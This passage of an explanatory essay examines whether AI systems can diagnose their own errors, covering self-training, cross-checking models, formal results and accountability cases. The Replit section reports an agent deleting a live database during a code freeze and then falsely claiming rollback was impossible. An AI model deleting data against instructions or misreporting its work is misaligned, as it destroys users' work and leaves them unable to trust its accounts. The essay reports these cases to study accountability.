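A chatbot asked about its goblins could not have made these comparisons from its own conversation, since they required records of other users' conversations, reward scores and outputs from different stages of training. Codex could help because OpenAI gave it some of that material.

### Bringing in outside evidence

In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. The remedies with the best results all restore some independent evidence.

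A small sample of true answers can be enough to tell when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their hardest training set, about 170 problems, and used the true answers to monitor accuracy. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on this sample as on the other tests, so a developer could have stopped there and kept most of the gain. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, as did taking all the labels from the original model instead of voting again at every step. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels provided much less of the useful update, so they may also slow learning.

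True answers can also replace some of the votes. Wang and colleagues show that it matters a great deal which ones a developer pays for. Suppose six of ten answers give the same wrong result and the other four are right. Voting rewards the six and penalizes the four, while scoring against the true answer does the reverse. If the other four are also wrong, scoring against the true answer gives all ten the same reward, so the model avoids learning the wrong answer but learns nothing else from that problem.

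Training stayed stable when Wang and colleagues obtained true answers for the problems where they would change the rewards most, but it still collapsed when they chose problems in other ways, including at random. Choosing the problems this way required having all the true answers in advance, so for practical use they trained small classifiers to predict which votes were wrong and which corrections would matter. With true answers for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat voting in mathematics and logic and closed much of the gap to training with every true answer.

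Liao and colleagues use a program as the outside check. A language model turns the reasoning behind each answer into a short piece of code and runs it, and an answer that matches the result gets extra votes. Suppose six tries give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. If the code confirms two of the four, and each confirmed answer counts as five votes, the right answer gets 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 votes against 6.

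Average scores rose by 1.5 to 2.9 points over ordinary voting in five small models. On a set of 500 problems, one of these models gained 0.2 points at the two easiest levels and 2.0 to 2.3 points at the three hardest. The largest relative gain, 31.6%, was a rise from 15.8% to 20.8% on a competition with only 30 problems, or one and a half more correct answers on average. The check may still miss errors that come from misreading the problem, because the code follows the answer's own reasoning.

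A system can also diagnose its failures and use the diagnoses to choose new training questions. In *Learning What to Practice* by Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), one model writes questions and another answers them, and votes determine which answers count as correct. A separate model compares a failed answer with one that matched the vote, looks for the earliest difference in reasoning and records it as a cause of error. Later questions target the most common causes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on five mathematics tests reached 72.3%, compared with 67.8% for a similar method without diagnosis.

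The diagnoses are less reliable than this gain may suggest. An answer counts as failed if it disagrees with the vote, so when the vote is wrong, the method can record correct reasoning as an error. Wei and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping questions on which the two leading answers are nearly tied. They also mark a cause as "mastered" when the model's answers agree with one another, which they acknowledge doesn't verify the answers.

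The most thorough attempt to find the source of an error before training on it comes from a food-delivery company. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's customer-service agent, which handles refunds, late orders and similar problems in seven regions. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model, which would keep learning from its failures. If a conversation failed because a tool returned the wrong order status, training on that conversation could teach the model to work around the broken tool.

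The CARE system separates noticing a failure from explaining it. An outside AI model continuously inspects conversations without information about which system produced them, and a second review must confirm each failure. The next step assigns the failure to the model under inspection, its written instructions, its tools, the inspection itself or the computing infrastructure. Where possible, the developers replay the conversation, changing the model, instructions and tools one at a time. If they can't isolate the cause, they record it as unknown or as having several causes. Only failures assigned to the model under inspection become training data.

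For each of these, CARE cuts the conversation at the agent's first wrong decision, and the outside model writes a correction using only what the agent could have known at that moment. In one example, a tool reported only that a courier had not picked up an order, but the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction may remove that claim, but it can't add an order status that appeared later, because that would train the agent to state things it can't know.

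The agent then learns from a copy of itself. The copy is given the diagnosis and the correction, while the agent being trained receives only the original conversation. Training moves the agent's word probabilities toward the copy's. This is still self-training, but the copy has information from outside.

Over five rounds, the agent's share of bad cases in a fixed simulated test fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first and last rounds. The agent correctly completed 94.1% of the simulated cases, up from 93.0%, while GPT-5.4 completed 96.8%. Customer satisfaction with the agent started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it, though the final difference was not statistically significant.

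A low rate of bad cases can also be misleading. When Jiang and colleagues used the same corrections with a different training method, the rate was even lower, at 1.88%, but that version passed almost every customer to a human immediately and completed only 15.1% of the cases.

These results are better evidence that the system works as a whole than that its diagnoses are correct. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the assigned causes were right, and they didn't compare training with and without the diagnoses. The surrounding software also changed between versions, so the trend may not be due entirely to the model. Jiang and colleagues have an outside model make the diagnoses because they expect a model that diagnoses its own failures to reinforce its own errors.

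## The argument that a system cannot vouch for itself

The developers of CARE chose an outside model for the diagnosis because of a worry that applies to any learning system, however capable. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A system produces its diagnosis of an error from the same data, parameters and processing that produced the error.
2. A fault in any of these can corrupt the diagnosis too.
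3. The system has no independent standard by which it could notice the corruption.
4. Therefore its diagnosis is not reliable.

The misprinted bridge date fits this pattern, since the assistant's own knowledge agrees with its wrong answer.

As stated, though, the argument seems too broad. Someone who adds up a bill twice uses the same brain both times, and people do catch mistakes that way. A model's diagnosis comes from the same system as its error, but that system has billions of parameters, and the diagnosis may not depend on the few that are at fault. Elhelo and colleagues disabled the components that supported a fact in one question format, and the model's answers in other formats stayed largely intact. Models can also sometimes report a concept that researchers have planted in their activations, even though those same activations produce the report.

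The other two premises can be compared with mathematical results, some of them much older than language models.

### Correcting a program with its own answers

Suppose a program P should compute a function f but gets some inputs wrong, and nobody has a list of the right answers. In 1993, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a method that can recover the right answer at any input, including those that P gets wrong, using little more than P itself. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how it works. The simplest case is a linear function, for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). It follows that

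f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. To find f(x), pick r at random, run P on x + r and on r, and subtract.

As an invented example, let f multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. P gets 10 of the 100 inputs wrong. One of them is x = 32, for which it returns 42 instead of 24. If r is 45, x + r is 77. P returns 39 for 77 and 15 for 45, and the difference is 24, the right answer.

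A try can fail only if P is wrong on r or on x + r. Each of these numbers, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs. If P is wrong on a share e of them, then

probability of a wrong result ≤ e + e = 2e

The bound on the risk of error, 20% here, holds for every x even though the two numbers depend on each other, as Goldreich (2016) notes in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*. Repeating the procedure with a new r each time and taking the most common result lowers the risk to at most about 10% with 3 tries, 1.2% with 11 and 0.1% with 21.

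Running P on 32 repeatedly would give 42 every time. The random r helps because it replaces the one question P gets wrong with questions from all over its range, where P is mostly right. The fault therefore corrupts P's direct answer but not the correction. The premise that a fault can corrupt the diagnosis is still true, but it doesn't follow that the diagnosis is unreliable.

The method requires P to be right on most inputs. We can partly test this using P's own answers, by choosing a and b at random and checking whether P(a) + P(b) equals P(a + b). The test must allow few failures. *Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) describes a function that fails only two ninths of these checks but differs from the nearest linear function on two thirds of its inputs. If the failure rate is below two ninths, P must agree with some linear function on all but at most that share of inputs.

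The linear function could still be the wrong one. A program that multiplies by 3 instead of 7 passes every check of this kind, and the correction method will then confirm its wrong answers. The full self-test therefore includes a second check, based on a fact about f that doesn't come from P. In this example, it tests whether P(a + 1) equals P(a) + 7.

### Which questions allow this

The method works for functions that are random self-reducible, meaning that the answer at any input is easy to calculate from the answers at a few other inputs, each of which is completely random when taken alone. According to Warmbrand, multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials can have this property. To multiply x by y, for example, one can split each number at random into two parts and add the four products of the parts, with a small adjustment. If the program is wrong on one pair of numbers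 in sixteen, each try fails at most a quarter of the time.

For decades, experts had to find such relationships by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) presents software that searches for them. It found them for 64 of 80 mathematical functions when a language model suggested which related inputs to try. More complicated relationships need a more accurate program. A polynomial of degree d may take d + 1 queries, which raises the bound on the error to (d + 1)e. If e is 10% and the degree is 4, the bound is 50%, and a majority of tries is no longer guaranteed to be right.

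Some problems allow a different kind of check. A research grant abstract on Grantome gives the example of a program that decides whether two graphs, or networks of points and lines, have the same structure. If the program answers yes and shows which points match, anyone can verify the match. If it answers no, the checker can secretly pick one of the two graphs, shuffle the names of its points, and run the program on the result and the first graph. If the two original graphs differ, a correct program's answer will always match the secret choice. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph could have come from either one, so the program can match the choice only half the time. A false "no" has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds.

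Most questions people ask a language model have neither kind of structure. No formula gives the opening year of one bridge from the opening years of several others chosen at random. Rewording the question is not a substitute, because the answer depends on the same fact however the question is worded. If the model has stored 1932, rewording is like running P on 32 again. It is also unclear what would count as a random question, or what share of all questions a model gets wrong. A model could use the method when multiplying large numbers, but using a calculator would be simpler.

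### Units that test one another

The premise that a system has no independent standard assumes that the system is a single piece. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (1966), Preparata, Metze and Chien considered a computer made of units that can test one another, with no outside tester. They assumed that a working unit's verdict on another unit is always right, while a faulty unit's verdict may be right or wrong.

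When two units test each other, the results may not show which one is faulty. Suppose at most one unit is faulty, and each unit's test finds the other faulty. Either one could be the faulty unit, because a faulty unit's test result can't be trusted. Repeating the tests could give the same results every time.

A third unit makes the difference. Suppose C is the only faulty unit and each unit tests the other two. A and B pass each other and both fail C. Whatever C's own tests report, only one explanation is possible:

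| Explanation | Does it fit the verdicts? |
|---|---|
| No unit is faulty | No, because A and B both failed C |
| Only A is faulty | No, because B would be working, and B failed C |
| Only B is faulty | No, because A would be working, and A failed C |
| Only C is faulty | Yes |

In general, if at most t of n units are faulty, a suitable set of tests can always identify all the faulty ones when

n ≥ 2t + 1

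and no set of tests can always do so when n is smaller. With n = 2t, the units might form two equal camps, each passing its own members and failing everyone else's. Either camp could be the faulty one.

If there are at least 2t + 1 units and at most t are faulty, at least t + 1 are working. If every unit tests every other, these working units pass one another in a closed loop. A working unit passes only working units, so the units in any such loop are either all working or all faulty. A loop of t + 1 units can't be all faulty, so its members are working, and their verdicts on the remaining units are correct.

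This result holds whatever test results the faulty units report, even if those results are coordinated. But it depends entirely on the limit t, which the tests can't establish. Preparata and colleagues point out that if every unit in a loop passes the next, either no unit in the loop is faulty or all of them are.

### When the units are copies of one model

A developer can run five copies of a model and have them check one another's answers. If two copies make a random slip and the other three don't, the majority can identify the slips. But if the model learned 1932 from the misprint, all five copies have the same fault and accept one another's answers. Adding more copies doesn't help, because they have the fault too.

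In practice, wrong answers from the same model match often, though not always. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

C = sum over wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ the number that give answer a. If a model answers 1932 four times and 1929 once, for instance, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

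The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same parameters. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems. It rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on science questions with four options, where C would be 0.33 if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three incorrect options. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

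Reasoning also made the model more accurate. The average share of problems it answered correctly less than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. So reasoning doesn't make voting a bad idea overall, but when a reasoning model is wrong, its answers are more likely to agree. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) likewise concludes that, when models check mathematical solutions, voting helps with occasional slips but reinforces a wrong rule that a model applies consistently.

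Different models also tend to make the same errors, so combining them helps less than it would if they erred independently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a comparison of 71 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more on their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

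*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results. Its panel of four models from different families was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. On 198 science problems, the panel was marked unanimously wrong 6 times, and 2 of those were grading mistakes. The error rate among unanimous science answers must be higher than 6 in 198 suggests, unless the panel agreed on every problem. In one of the real errors, all four models made the same assumption about an accelerating object and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

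Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why variety may help less than developers hope. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. The share that both accept is 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they are identical. In one set of experiments, which used models' internal states to judge claims, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. For the two 10% checkers, that difference would lower the share from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured share fell by about as much, from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a second way of reading the internal states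 it was slightly higher for pairs from different families. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. They gave two checkers pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the checkers' tendency to say yes, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the checkers' written verdicts.

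In the remaining shared errors, at least one of the two checkers accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict. A model that has wrongly learned that the bridge opened in 1932 will accept the claim that it opened after 1930 and reject the claim that it opened earlier, so it never contradicts itself. Logical consistency is a standard the system can apply to itself, but it is least useful against faults the system has learned thoroughly.

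### Learning what is false from what is true

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest formal support for the argument. They study a detector that has to decide whether a model can produce any false statement, that is, whether the set G of statements the model can produce lies entirely within the set K of true statements.

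The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, but it is not given K. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a statement is true in a given world and whether the model can produce it. It has unlimited time and computing power, but after some finite number of steps its verdict must be right and stay right.

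Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible only if a learner could identify the true world from the same examples. Dana Angluin proved that such identification requires each world L on the list to have a finite set T of true statements, such that no other world on the list contains T and lies strictly inside L. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes the classic results on this problem as drastically negative.

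Suppose, for example, that statement n is "The bridge was open in its nth year". In one possible world the bridge stays open forever, and in each of the others it closes for good after some year. The model can produce all these statements, so it makes false ones unless the bridge stays open forever.

An opponent chooses the order of the examples and begins by repeating that the bridge was open in year 1. The bridge may have closed after that, so the detector must eventually report that the model makes false statements. When it does, the opponent adds year 2 and repeats both statements until the detector makes the same report again, then adds year 3, and so on. If this never ends, every year appears, so the bridge never closed and the detector has kept raising false alarms about a model that is always right. If the detector ever stops raising alarms, the opponent adds no more years. In that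 case the bridge did close, and the detector is wrong forever. True examples alone can't show whether a year is missing because the bridge had closed or because the example hasn't arrived yet.

Labeled false statements make detection possible for every countable list of worlds. The detector receives every possible statement, marked true or false, and reports an error as soon as it finds one marked false that the model can produce. Any false statement the model can make will eventually appear with its label, and if there are none, the detector never raises an alarm. Karbasi and colleagues see this result as support for training on human feedback, but whoever supplied the labels has already decided what is false, and the detector only compares the model's possible statements with those labels.

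The theorem is less damaging to real systems than it appears. It assumes error-free examples, unlimited computing power, no prompts, and statements that are all clearly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications mostly favor the detector, so real detection should be harder. That is fair for the error-free examples and unlimited computing power. But the theorem also requires a permanently correct verdict on everything a model could ever produce, which is far more than a useful error detector needs. And it addresses only whether a model can make any false statement, which everyone already knows today's models can. It doesn't address which statement is false or where the error came from.

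The possible worlds in the bridge example also leave out denials. If the records included "The bridge was closed in its sixth year", a true statement would show that another one was false. If every world contained either each statement or its denial, but not both, no world could be a subset of another. Angluin's condition would then hold, and detection from true examples would be possible. Real text falls between these two cases. Few pages deny that a bridge opened in 1932, but a page that gives 1923 as the opening year rules out 1932 for any reader who knows that a bridge opens only once.

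The theorem applies equally to any detector with the same evidence, whether it is the model itself, a different model or a person. In the same framework, a learner given only true examples can eventually produce nothing but new true statements, provided each world has infinitely many true statements, because it can stick to safe ones. A system could therefore be right without anyone being able to confirm it from those examples.

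### What remains of the argument

The premises show that a diagnosis, like a circular check, is no evidence about a fault if it would come out the same with or without that fault. They don't show that a system's diagnosis of its own errors is unreliable in general. The correction method works when the errors in P are scattered, because a random r leads away from them, but it fails against a program that consistently multiplies by 3. Similarly, comparing three units can expose a fault in one of them, but not a fault that all three share.

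A system can therefore find many of its own errors without being able to vouch that it has none. To find them, it can use resources such as a rule of arithmetic, a contradiction or an intact record in its memory. To vouch for itself, it would also have to show that the fault hasn't reached those resources. Its own test results can't show that, because a fault that reached all those resources could produce the same results as no fault. The assurance has to come from knowledge of how somebody built the system, or from evidence that the fault could not have affected. An outside model doesn't necessarily provide such evidence. If it learned from the same forty web pages, it will also answer 1932, even though the date on the bridge's plaque is still 1923.

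## Accountability: who can give a reliable account of an error

If an agent leaves a bridge off a city's inspection list, the people who cross the bridge deserve an explanation, and they can't rely on the agent for one. Accountability is the duty to explain a failure, take responsibility for it and fix it. This duty is separate from causing or describing the error. The newspaper that misprinted the date caused the error, but it isn't responsible for the inspection. The agent can't pay for repairs or lose its job, even if it describes its mistake fluently. The city is accountable for the list, even if none of its employees made a mistake.

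*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question, judge and perhaps penalize it, such as a government agency or the people harmed. The party need not have caused the harm. A society may choose it because it has the money to pay or is best placed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes legal liability as a question of who must compensate for harm. Accountability is broader, because a company can pay damages without explaining what went wrong.

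### Many hands and a convenient culprit

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described several barriers to accountability for computer systems, including one she called the problem of many hands. Companies build software in teams, on top of other people's software, and run it on other companies' hardware. The most visible cause of a failure is often far from where someone made the important decision.

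Another barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Nissenbaum argued that once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part other people played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet is a cause but has no intentions.

Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that learning systems raise two barriers to accountability. First, different people may choose the data, design the model, train it and monitor it, and many products start from a model that another company trained. Second, developers have a new excuse for errors. If a skin-cancer detector is expected to be 94% accurate, its developer can describe any misdiagnosis as one of the expected six in a hundred. That may be true, but the misdiagnosis may still have come from a specific fault that somebody could have found and fixed.

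The paper calls tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge". This seems too optimistic for errors that come from training data, because the methods for finding the responsible examples are still unreliable. The description is more reasonable for faults in the software around a model, as two investigations by Anthropic show.

### Three faults that looked like one worse model

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* denies that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand, and traces the complaints to three faults in the serving software:

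- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer contexts. The share was 0.8% at first, but it rose after a routine change to the distribution of traffic on August 29 and reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.
- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so an English reply might contain Thai characters. This affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
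- **Missing tokens.** On August 26, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, each independently, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. But a user whose request reached the wrong server tended to be sent back there, so some people got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

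The mixture of symptoms misled the staff as well as the users. Each fault had different effects on different platforms, and the early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints jumped on August 29, the staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The compiler fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

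An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault. Engineers added it in December 2024, when they noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the root cause, and the deeper fault began to affect users.

The compiler error has the best evidence of the three faults, because a short program reproduced it. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which makes this a counterfactual test of whether the hardware was the cause. The evidence is weaker for Opus 3, where users' reports were only consistent with the fault, and for Sonnet 4, where engineers never reproduced the fault and reversed the change as a precaution. For the routing fault, Anthropic reports how many requests went to the wrong servers, but not how much worse the answers were.

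Even an honest early account can be incomplete, and the company's account also changed as evidence came in. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described two faults on September 9 and added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12. Its postmortem, published by September 17, described three faults.

### A setting, lost reasoning and a line of text

In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes:

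| Change | Dates | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning removed from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers | 3% drop on one evaluation |

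Anthropic deliberately chose the lower effort setting after its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company later called the change the wrong tradeoff. Changing the setting back can show that it caused the drop in quality, but only people can answer for the decision to accept that drop.

Engineers meant the software to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a coding mistake, the software cleared it on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions. If a user had asked Claude why it was repeating itself, it could only have guessed, because the fault had removed the relevant text from its context.

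This fault passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Afterwards, Anthropic asked two Claude models to review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the related code to read, but Opus 4.6 didn't. A single test on a known bug is weak evidence of general ability, but it suggests that a model can sometimes find a fault in the software around it if somebody supplies the code.

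The last change was to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A new line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

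That result is only moderately strong evidence because Anthropic doesn't report how many questions the evaluation contained. If a score fell from 80% to 77%, with a separate set of 500 questions for each version, the 95% interval for the change would run from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. Running many evaluations also makes it more likely that at least one score will drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed a similar result, and removing one line was a small enough change that moderate evidence was enough to justify it.

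InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's findings don't verify all her claims, but they closely match the symptoms she reported. A user can tell from session files like these that an agent's behavior has changed, but not which change on the company's side was responsible.

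The faults that the two investigations found lay in the servers, the code, a setting and a prompt, not in the model's parameters. An investigator could have inspected every parameter and traced every training example without finding any of them. The software developer Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the models were not to blame for the problems in spring 2026.

Anthropic explained the failures, reversed the changes and, in April 2026, reset usage limits for all subscribers. That covers much of what accountability requires. But the company investigated itself, and outsiders can't check most of its figures.

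### What the Replit agent got wrong

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025). It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and, according to Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked".

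The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data with a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, and claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database. AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of July 19: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack points out that Replit's documentation had already stated that a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin could have disproved the agent's claim by reading the documentation or trying the rollback.

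The rest of the confession varies in reliability. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. The claim about "months of work" is doubtful, because Lemkin had been using the agent for only nine days, according to an interview with Masad quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent's claim that it panicked can't be confirmed from the published record. A model could say this because people often explain rash actions that way, regardless of what happened in its own processing. Lemkin didn't publish all his prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't reconstruct the run.

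The confession also drew attention to the least useful explanation, that the agent had "panicked". Even if it had, it could delete the data only because Replit had given it access to the live database. The code freeze was just an instruction to the agent, with no lock to enforce it. Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Only the company could fix these problems, and it began to separate development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

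### What an investigator needs

A reliable account needs a record of what happened. Anthropic could measure the routing fault because it could count the requests that reached the wrong servers. For an agent, the log should include every tool call and its result, since the agent's later summary may be wrong.

The investigator also needs to know which versions of the data, model, prompt, settings and surrounding software were in use. Without dated versions, nobody can match a rise in complaints to a change made the same day. OpenAI's goblin investigation likewise depended on outputs from different stages of training.

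Logs and saved versions narrow down the possible causes of an error, but confirming a cause usually takes a rerun under the original conditions, or many reruns if chance is involved.

Finally, the investigator must be able to reach a conclusion without relying on the system's explanation. That explanation can still be a useful hypothesis, and another model can help search the logs or code, but someone has to test the explanation and whatever the other model finds. When an error causes serious harm, the investigator should also be independent of the company, which has its own reasons to prefer some explanations to others.

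### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The EU amended the law in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new text. The main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

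| What an account needs | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Logs | The system must be able to record events automatically, and the provider must generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Versions | Documentation must identify the versions of the system and relevant software and, where relevant, describe the training data; the provider must keep it for 10 years |
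| Reruns | The articles on logging and incidents don't require a copy that can be rerun, but the provider must inform authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes |
| Independent investigator | The provider investigates serious incidents itself, but authorities can request its logs and documentation |

The Act reduces the problem of many hands by naming a provider in advance, so the authorities know whom to ask before anybody has found the source of the error. The provider must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply.

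The records may still not be detailed enough to trace some errors. If a system learned a wrong date from a misprint, six months of event logs won't show which page the misprint was on, and a general description of the training data probably won't either. It is also unclear whether a one-line change to a system prompt would count as a new version.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The rules on logging (Article 12), documentation and log retention take effect on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

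*Article 73*'s duty to report serious incidents has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't start until 2027 and 2028, so the duty may have little practical effect before then. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the postponed duties.

Under Article 73, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay. It may submit an incomplete report first, which is sensible given that Anthropic's account changed within days.

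These rules would probably not have covered the Claude or Replit cases. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Several weeks of worse answers don't normally meet that definition, and general coding tools are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report incidents, but only serious ones.

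### The privacy objection

Keeping logs can harm users. People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and anything a company stores may later leak or be used for another purpose. Anthropic's privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company says this protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults of 2025. Under the AI Act, data protection law can also override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

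But many investigations need little or no private text. To find the routing fault, an engineer needs to know only which kind of server handled a request. Checking the effort setting or the version of the system prompt doesn't require reading the request either. A program can check for out-of-place Thai characters without anyone reading the replies, and Anthropic has added tests for such characters to its release process. Users can also choose to report a conversation or, like Laurenzo, analyze their own logs.

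The objection is much stronger for rare faults that depend on the exact wording of a private conversation. If nobody reports the conversation and the company keeps no copy, the company may never find the source. It should record the cause as unknown, as CARE's developers do, even if the model can generate a more satisfying explanation.
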